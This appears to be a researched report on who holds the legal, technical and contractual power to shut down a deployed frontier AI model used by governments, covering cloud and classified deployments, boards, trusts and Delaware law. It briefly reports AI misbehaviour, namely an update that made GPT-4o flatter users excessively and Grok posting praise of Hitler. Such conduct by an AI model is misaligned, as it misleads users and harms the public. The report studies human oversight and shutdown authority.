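# Who can order the shutdown of a deployed frontier AI model that governments use

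## What a shutdown order is and who is placed to give one

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the most capable of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training and a server loads to answer requests. Governments, businesses and the public use these models. United States intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A deployed model is one that customers are already using, as opposed to one still in training or internal testing. A shutdown order is an instruction to stop a model answering requests, for all users or for a named group.

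Many people can claim the authority to order the shutdown of a model that a government uses, but very few can make the order take effect everywhere the model runs.

### Three questions in one

The question of who can shut a model down usually combines three questions: who has the legal authority to order a stop, who can physically carry it out, and who has a duty to act when the order arrives. These may be three different parties. An engineer at a cloud firm may be able to unload a model in minutes but have no right to decide to do so. A Commerce Department official may have the right to forbid the model's release to foreigners but no access to the systems that run it. A contractor that runs a copy for the army has that access, but it answers to the army and can treat a shutdown call from the developer as a request.

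*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system, and institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on it. The paper adds that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". That seems right for both kinds of control, since a legal power may fail when it is first challenged in court and a switch may fail when it is first used.

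*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop at all in roughly eighty per cent of them. Where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The percentages are uncertain because two language models coded the incidents, and it is hard to judge what might have stopped an incident. The distinction is still useful because a new statute would not supply missing technical means.

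The duty to act, which gets less attention than the other two, can come from an employment contract, a commercial contract, a statute or a court order, and each of those binds only certain people. For example, a chief executive can dismiss one of her engineers for ignoring an instruction, but not someone who works for the cloud firm.

### Kinds of stop

"Shutdown" covers several acts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out measures for a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model already on sale, from blocking one user to destroying the model.

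The simplest measure is to withdraw one model for everyone. Developers routinely do this for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, uses "shut down" to mean that a model is no longer accessible. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most generally available models and less for specialised variants and previews, but reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it. An emergency withdrawal is therefore technically much the same as a scheduled retirement, but without the notice.

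A narrower order cuts off one customer or one class of users. The developer blocks named accounts or blocks everyone except a list of approved ones. This works only if the developer can tell who belongs to the class. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, but the company could not sort its users by nationality. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone.

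A developer can also replace the faulty model with an older one. Customers keep a service, though a worse one. The older model may share the fault, and then the developer has to withdraw several versions. The switch is also not always automatic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, warns in *Model lifecycle* that requests to a retired model fail and that customers must move to another model themselves.

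Disabling tools is milder still. Tools let a model browse the web, run code or operate other software. Without them, it can write answers but can't act on them. O'Brien and colleagues list related limits on how many requests a user may send, how much text the model can take in and which outputs a filter lets through.

An order to stop serving customers does not halt internal use or training unless it mentions them. The developer's own staff may still be using the withdrawn model or training its successor.

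Some of these measures are also easier to undo than others. A developer can quickly restore a withdrawn model if the weights are intact, but nobody can recover the weights once the last copy is gone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a full shutdown breaks the products other firms have built on a model, which could lead to deaths in some industries. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks for safety-critical customers in advance, and to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or stop a model.

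### Four ways a request reaches a model

Who can carry out a shutdown depends on where the model's weights are stored, who runs the servers and who issues the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let users in). There are four common arrangements.

| Channel | Weights | Servers | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, on machines it owns or rents | Developer |
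| Commercial cloud | Cloud firm, in a copy from the developer | Cloud firm | Cloud firm and the customer's administrator |
| Isolated deployment | Agency or its contractor, in a fixed copy | Agency or its contractor | Agency |
| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Whoever runs the copy | None needed from the developer |

On the **developer's own service**, a user's program sends a question over the internet with a key that identifies the account. The developer's system checks the key and passes the question to a server that has the weights loaded. The model produces a reply, which filters may screen before it goes back to the program. The developer can stop this process at any step without anyone else's help. It can cancel the key, remove the model from the list of available models, or unload the weights.

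A model on a **commercial cloud** looks almost identical to the user, but it runs on the cloud firm's systems. The developer delivers the model to the firm, which makes its own copies. AWS's *Data protection* states that on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts that hold the copies, and that developers have no access to those accounts, to the logs or to customers' questions and answers. Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. Based on these descriptions, a developer that wants its model shut down has to ask the host to do it.

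The contract between the developer and the host determines how fast the host must comply. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, which may differ from the developer's. AWS makes an exception for one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which follows OpenAI's terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. The customer can also cut off its own users' access. An administrator enables a model for the organisation's account, after which AWS lets every user in the account call it. In the region that Amazon keeps for United States government work, an administrator can later remove access to most models and can block calls to the rest through an access policy, according to AWS's *Configuring Bedrock foundation model access in GovCloud*.

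Both of these channels are hosted access, meaning that someone else runs the model remotely and can cut off access to it. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls, concludes that a government order can take a model away from customers abroad who use it through a commercial interface, at any time and without notice. One episode is weak evidence for "at any time", but nothing in the technical setup prevents it.

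In an **isolated deployment**, the customer runs a fixed copy of the model on a closed network that the developer cannot reach. The developer hands over the weights, a contractor or cloud firm with the right clearances loads them onto servers inside the network, and the customer tests the model before approving it for use. Users log in with government credentials, and their questions and the model's answers stay on the network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is in place on the Pentagon's systems. Palantir, a defence software company, hosts it there. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The work around the swap is slow, because a replacement must pass security reviews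 and staff must detach the old model from each piece of software built on it.

A developer can, however, keep some access to a classified deployment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with safety filters that OpenAI operates and updates and with cleared OpenAI staff involved. (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) This is OpenAI's own account of its contract, and being able to update a filter is not quite the same as being able to turn off the model. Still, a developer in that position has some control over the deployed system, which Anthropic did not have, according to the court's findings.

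With **open weights**, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone may download them and run the model on a laptop or a rented server. Users don't need an access key from the developer, so it can't cut them off by cancelling one. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, concludes that a power to switch models off applies fully only to closed models that a vendor hosts, and that for open models the useful time to intervene is before publication. A cloud firm can still stop the copies on its own machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down runaway systems is relatively straightforward in data centres and much harder once copies have spread to personal computers, and the same is true of any model. If a closed model's weights leak, it ends up in the same position as an open one.

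### Who the actors are

Inside the developer, the **chief executive** gives the everyday orders and employees carry them out. The **board of directors** can overrule or replace the chief executive. At some developers, a **trust or non-profit foundation** chooses some or all of the directors, which gives it indirect influence over a shutdown. None of these people normally operates the servers, so their orders depend on engineers obeying them and have no force outside the company.

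The **cloud firm** and the **prime contractor** often have the most physical control but the least say over policy. The prime contractor contracts directly with the government and may supply another firm's model as part of a larger system. If the developer tells it to stop and the agency tells it to continue, it is in a difficult position because it has a contract with each.

On the government's side, the **contracting officer** has the legal authority to sign, change or end a federal contract. The officer can order a contractor to stop work but can't switch off the model directly. The agency's **security officials**, including its chief information officer, decide what may run on its networks and can block a model there. In February and March 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. Both were acting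 on a presidential instruction that the US District Court for the Northern District of California held unlawful in August. The developer had no part in carrying out those stops.

**Regulators can** command a private company only as far as a statute allows. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, so an official who wants to shut down a model must use a power that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as export control. The **President** can direct federal agencies to stop using a product, but generally needs a statute to do more. **Courts** can order a stop, forbid one or lift one, but only when somebody brings a case, and they depend on the parties to carry out the ruling.

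### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a model called Heron. The public uses Heron through Larkfield's website and interface. A civilian agency that handles benefit claims uses it through a commercial cloud. A defence department uses it on a classified network, where a prime contractor runs a fixed copy. Larkfield's researchers show the chief executive a serious fault in Heron, and she orders it shut down.

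Larkfield's engineers remove Heron from the list of available models, and public access to it ends within minutes. Every new request fails or goes to the older Heron 2. Products that other firms built on Heron break unless those firms have arranged a fallback. Agents running on Heron stall because each step they take needs another answer from the model. Anything they have already started, such as a program running on a customer's machine or a payment in progress, continues. Larkfield's staff can also keep using Heron to write code until someone remembers to extend the order to internal use.

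At lunchtime Heron is still running at the benefits agency, because the cloud firm holds its own copy. Larkfield has sent the cloud firm's staff an urgent message, and the contract between the two firms determines whether they must act on it that day or may first give customers notice. The agency need not wait for them. Its administrator can block Heron on the agency's account that afternoon if its security officials agree that the fault is serious. If the agency would rather keep Heron, it can protest, and the contracting officer can argue that the supplier owes the government a working service. But once the cloud firm unloads the weights, the agency can only argue for money or for the model's return.

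The classified copy keeps running, possibly for months. The chief executive can call the prime contractor, explain the fault, refuse to supply the next version and withdraw her own staff. She can also claim that further use breaches Larkfield's licence, if its terms support the claim. But only the contractor's engineers can unload the weights, and they will want an instruction from the department. The department then has to choose between keeping a model with a known fault and having no model until a replacement passes a security review. It may reasonably keep Heron and tell its analysts to check the output.

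If the President instead orders federal agencies to stop using Heron, the agency's administrator blocks the account and the department tells its contractor to unload the copy. The public keeps using Heron as before.

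## 2023 to 2025: boards, trusts and committees with power to stop a model

In the invented example, Larkfield's chief executive wanted her model shut down. If she had refused, the decision would have passed to her board. OpenAI's board used its power over a chief executive in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but within five days it had agreed to take him back.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

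OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary and had a claim on its profits, but had no seat on the non-profit's board and no vote in choosing its members. The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority of four could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could vote to reverse the decision.

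On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. They publicly accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the board but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard about the decision shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. The directors negotiated with him, then on Sunday night replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees signed it,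 according to Fortune (2026). Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, and could have done so if they were willing to govern a company with almost no staff. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale looked doubtful without Altman.

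ChatGPT kept running throughout the dispute over Altman. If the board had ordered the withdrawal of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, instead of removing Altman, it would have needed the cooperation of the same two groups that defeated it in that dispute. OpenAI's engineers would have had to take the model offline, and Microsoft would have had to do the same with the copy on its own cloud.

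The dismissal is weaker evidence of how engineers would have responded to a shutdown order, though. Fortune repeats reports that the directors acted partly over safety, but WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion. Engineers who would not accept the unexplained loss of their chief executive might well agree to take one model offline for a week if the board showed them test results.

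Some critics think boards like this have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told Fortune that the directors could do what they liked, regardless of the damage to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. An investor could say the same of an AI board that withdrew a profitable model over a mistaken fear. But Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, which kept selling the ice cream.

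### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2020, tried to give its directors a reason to resist commercial pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Anthropic says this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose directors.

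Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* the trust's power to elect a majority of the company's board "over time". The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share rose as the company reached set dates and fundraising totals. At the end of 2025 it had still chosen only two of the five directors, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kreps left the following month, and with his seat empty the trust's appointees were only half of a board of six, too few to outvote the other directors in an emergency.

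The best description of the current rules is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The prospectus describes five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
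| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Public investors who disagree with the trust or the founders can't outvote them and can only sell their shares.

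Anthropic's trustees cannot order anyone to shut down a model. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can give advice and elect and remove directors.

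Suppose the trustees become convinced that Claude has a dangerous fault, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, disagrees. The trustees can take their evidence to the four directors they elected. If all four are persuaded, they can outvote the other three, order Claude withdrawn, and replace Amodei if he refuses to carry out the order. If one of the four sides with Amodei, the vote fails. The trust can then replace that director, but the new one will want to read the evidence before voting. The whole process could take days or weeks. Each director has to decide independently, because directors owe their legal duties to the corporation, not to the trustees who elected them.

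The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know, so someone inside the company has to find a fault and tell them about it. The trust is therefore better placed to change a board that has been careless for a year than to stop a model at short notice.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's original design, announced in 2023, let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust's power grew. Anthropic defended the arrangement as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

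The 2026 prospectus gave the founders and employees much of this power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That is his interpretation of a long legal document, and no one has tested it in practice. If he is right, Anthropic's share structure allows something like the alliance that brought Altman back to OpenAI, except that employees could use an ordinary legal procedure, voting with the founders, instead of having to threaten to resign.

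There is a reasonable case for this, because five trustees who meet occasionally may misjudge a technical risk, and the staff who build the model know more about it. But employees also own shares, and a shutdown could cost them a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. The Tech Portal reports that the company had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, it could afford to withdraw a model for a few weeks, but a long withdrawal of its main products would be much harder to afford.

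Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote, according to Popular AI. Anthropic told investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but also warned that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports. The company has also disclosed that it might give up revenue for safety, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't warned.

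The balance will change as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone, though he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the founders' special share ends, the board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This makes a hostile takeover harder.

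Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. They are only two of the seven directors, so they can only recommend that the board stop a model, unless the board has delegated that decision to them.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. It confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and it does not plan to list before 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz). The public terms of its governance date from its reorganisation in October 2025.

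The commercial business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control, while Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time. This gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of Anthropic's directors. But the two OpenAI boards had almost the same members at the time of the reorganisation, and Altman sat on both, so the Foundation was unlikely to dismiss the company's directors for deciding to keep a model running.

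The Safety and Security Committee is the main exception to this overlap. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the company made it an independent committee of the board with authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. After the reorganisation it became a committee of the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

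The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had a say in these terms. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed these two not to oppose its reorganisation. In return, it undertook to keep the committee and its power to halt releases. It also agreed that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security, and that it would notify the attorneys general of important changes to its governance. Neither attorney general gained the right to order a model offline. Either could take OpenAI to court for breaking its undertakings, but that would be slow. The undertakings do make it difficult for OpenAI to abolish the committee quietly.

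It is less clear whether the committee can stop a model that customers are already using. The undertakings let it require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even when the company's own rules would permit the release. The most natural reading is that this power applies before launch, because "release" usually means the moment a company makes a product available, and the company's release rules deal with the same moment. On this reading, the committee could block the next version of GPT but not withdraw the current one.

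The committee's authority could be read more broadly to cover models already in use, since safety measures can apply to a live model as well as a new one, and a developer that offers a model every day is arguably still releasing it. The committee could also make a live model less useful by blocking its updates. But a chief executive who wanted to resist could reasonably argue that the committee had exceeded its authority, and settling that dispute might take longer than the emergency lasted.

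Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, the full board can reverse management's decisions and require a different course, and nothing limits that power to the period before launch. The committee's safest way to get a deployed model withdrawn is therefore to persuade the board. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release.

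### Members from government and the military

In late 2025, the committee's four members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until 2024, and Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive.

Anthropic has fewer links to the military but several to government. Liddell is on its board, and its trustees have included Richard Fontaine, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council before becoming a trustee in 2025. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

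Members with national security backgrounds can be useful when a government is the customer. Nakasone knows how an intelligence agency would cope with losing a tool, and he can probably discuss classified uses that Kolter could not. But someone who spent a career in an agency may give its needs too much weight. No public evidence shows that either company's members have favored or discounted an agency's needs in a decision about a model.

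### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no trust or foundation above the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes in Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power in his hands.

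Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's shares in the same tradition as those of the New York Times Company, where a family's special shares elect most of the directors. The trust more closely resembles the New York Times arrangement. The founders' 50.1 per cent looks more like Zuckerberg's position, except that seven people share it.

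A controlling shareholder makes some shutdowns easier. If Zuckerberg wants Meta to withdraw a model, no director or investor can stop him, and as chief executive he can give the order himself. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, the directors opposing the chief executive had a legal majority, but nearly all the staff supported him.

A board will have difficulty stopping a model if the company's controlling shareholder wants to keep it running. Directors can vote against him, but he can replace them at the next election or sooner, and other shareholders can't outvote him. Meta's management resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years, and in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Courts and regulators had more effect than shareholders, but they took a long time.

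Google can shut down its models more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can, because it owns the cloud that serves them. Its chief executive can order both the engineers who develop a model and those who run the cloud to stop it, but not a customer that runs an isolated copy.

### Who stops a model day to day

A board meets a few times a year, so managers make nearly all decisions about live models. Each large developer has published a safety framework that describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities and who decides how to respond. The versions in force in 2025 differed in how directly they addressed models already in use.

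| Developer | Who decides | Provision for a model in service |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one if no adequate safeguard is available |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | The board may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Continued review of the safeguards after launch |
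| Meta | Senior managers, after an internal review | Few; the main decision comes before release |
| xAI | Managers responsible for each risk | Temporary full shutdown if running the system would make a catastrophe materially more likely |

Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks were the most explicit about shutdown. Both let the company's own executives decide whether the conditions for a shutdown exist and whether to carry one out. The companies can also rewrite these policies, and Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development from its policy in February 2026. Meta's emphasis on the decision before release made sense while it was publishing its main models as open weights.

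Managers stopped or restricted live systems in this period, usually because of public embarrassment. In February 2024 Google suspended the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter users excessively, and restored the previous version within days. In July 2025 xAI temporarily stopped its Grok chatbot from posting written replies on the social network X after it had praised Hitler. All three companies acted quickly, on systems they ran themselves, to address faults the public could see. Managers would find it harder to stop a model that customers like over a fault that only laboratory tests reveal.

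Customers can also press a company to restore a model it has withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for commercial reasons, not because of an emergency. Many users had grown attached to the older model and complained loudly, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

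## What directors owe when safety and government revenue conflict

Directors with enough votes to withdraw a model may still hesitate for fear that stockholders will sue them for giving up a large government agreement over a danger that may never materialise. Under Delaware law, they have little to fear if they review the evidence and have no personal stake in the outcome. The law would usually protect them too if they reviewed that evidence and kept the model running. Delaware's rules matter most because, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026), nearly all the leading developers are incorporated there.

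### How a board reaches a decision

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* allows a majority of the directors to hold a meeting and a majority of those present to decide, unless the company requires more. On a board of seven, four directors could join a telephone call and three of them could vote to withdraw a model. If all seven agree in writing, they don't have to meet. But directors who rush may have trouble showing later that they had informed themselves before deciding.

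A board can leave daily decisions to officers, and it can give a committee of directors almost all of its powers. The main exceptions are changes to the bylaws and matters that stockholders must approve, and withdrawing a model normally involves neither. So a board could authorise two directors to shut down a model without consulting the others.

Directors don't have to test models themselves. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees, board committees or carefully chosen outside experts. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera (2026) warns that a board may lose this protection if it hands over all oversight of an important AI system and never checks whether the arrangement still works.

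### Whether an expensive shutdown breaches a director's duty

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of care and loyalty, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, not for their own or anyone else's benefit. When stockholders challenge a decision, courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors met both duties. Unless the stockholders rebut it, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise.

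A stockholder who sued over a lost government agreement would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, failed to inform themselves, acted in bad faith, or did something no reasonable person would approve. That is difficult if the minutes show that they read and discussed the test results. Directors are allowed to consider the lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation that a disaster would bring. Even careless directors might not have to pay, because Section 102(b)(7) lets a company's certificate free them from damages for breaching the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause.

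The best authority for the opposite view is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. The founders of the classified advertising site Craigslist had adopted defences against eBay, a minority stockholder, partly to protect the site's public-service culture. The court struck down some of these defences and held that directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. A chief executive who asked her board to lose money purely for humanity's sake would risk a similar ruling, but she would be giving an ordinary business reason if she told the board that a disaster could ruin the company.

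Courts give directors far more freedom to withdraw a product, which is a much more routine decision, than they do when directors sell the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

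A board acting in good faith may also break a contract if performing it would hurt the company more than paying damages, a choice lawyers call efficient breach. A developer's board could stop serving a government customer mid-contract and have the company pay whatever the contract requires. The customer could sue the company, but stockholders would have little basis for suing the directors.

Delaware courts treat a knowing violation of law as bad faith, even if the profit would far exceed the fine. The business judgment rule then doesn't apply, the certificate of incorporation can't excuse the directors from damages, and stockholders may not have to prove that the company lost money. In *duty of oversight*, CLS Blue Sky Blog's collection of commentary on these cases, Robert Rhee (2026) treats knowing illegality and failures of oversight as separate forms of bad faith.

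Directors can refuse an official's contractual demand if they are willing to accept the consequences. If the official turns that demand into a binding order under a statute, they can't knowingly defy it, whether it requires the company to keep supplying a model or to withdraw it. If their lawyers think the order is invalid, the safest course is usually to comply and ask a court to lift it.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

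Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations, so their directors do not have to present every safety decision as good for profits. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require them to balance profit against the stated benefit and the interests of the people affected, but do not specify how much weight each should get. A board may therefore either give up $200 million to avoid a small risk to the public or accept the risk and keep the money.

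Section 365(b) protects either choice if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Balancing the competing interests badly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise. A stockholder who proved that the board had balanced them badly might get a court to change the decision, but would probably not get any money from the directors.

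Only stockholders can bring such a case, and section 367 requires them to hold between them at least 2 per cent of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 per cent and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50 in November 2026, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, while 2 per cent of the company was worth about $40 billion. Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for investors to sue over the balance, whether they care about safety or want more revenue. OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so its stockholders need the full 2 per cent, which Microsoft far exceeds with its stake of roughly 27 per cent.

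People outside the company have no such claim, because section 365(b) says that directors owe them no duty merely because the company's conduct affects them or they would gain from its public benefit. If a faulty model led an agency to stop a family's benefits, the family could not sue the developer's directors for balancing competing interests badly. It might sue the company for negligence or over a defective product, usually after the harm had happened. A reasonable argument for this rule is that almost everyone has some interest in how a frontier model behaves, and if they could all sue, directors would face claims whichever way they decided.

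The balancing duty thus mostly permits directors to withdraw a dangerous model but doesn't require them to. If they keep it in service, they can't claim that the law left them no choice. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test of Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance on such a decision.

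### Liability for leaving a dangerous model running

Stockholders could also sue directors for failing to stop a model. They would rely on the duty of oversight, which lawyers call *Caremark* after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. The judge in that case set a very high bar for liability. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* quotes his example of the kind of failure required, "an utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists".

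In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a breach. Directors may have made no good-faith attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or they may have had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, so negligence is not enough. In a case about Disney the same year, which Open Casebook reproduces, the court accepted a definition of bad faith as intentional dereliction of duty and conscious disregard of one's responsibilities.

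Several cases since 2019 have survived the directors' attempts to have them thrown out.

| Case | What stockholders alleged | Early ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Marchand* (2019) | An ice cream maker's board had no system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak | Claim could proceed |
| *Clovis* (2019) | A drug company's board ignored signs that the trial of its main drug was breaking the rules | Claim could proceed |
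| *Chou* (2020) | A drug distributor's board ignored years of warnings about illegal repackaging of cancer drugs | Claim could proceed |
| *Boeing* (2021) | The board had no adequate system for monitoring aircraft safety and disregarded warnings once the 737 MAX was in service | Claim could proceed |
| *SolarWinds* (2022) | The board neglected cybersecurity before hackers used the company's software to enter federal agencies | Dismissed |

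The successful complaints involved potentially deadly products in industries with detailed safety laws. SolarWinds' customers suffered a serious intrusion, but the stockholders couldn't point to facts showing that the directors had acted in bad faith or knowingly let the company break the law. If an AI developer's model gives a government analyst bad advice, a case against the directors could resemble either Boeing or SolarWinds, depending on the consequences and the applicable law.

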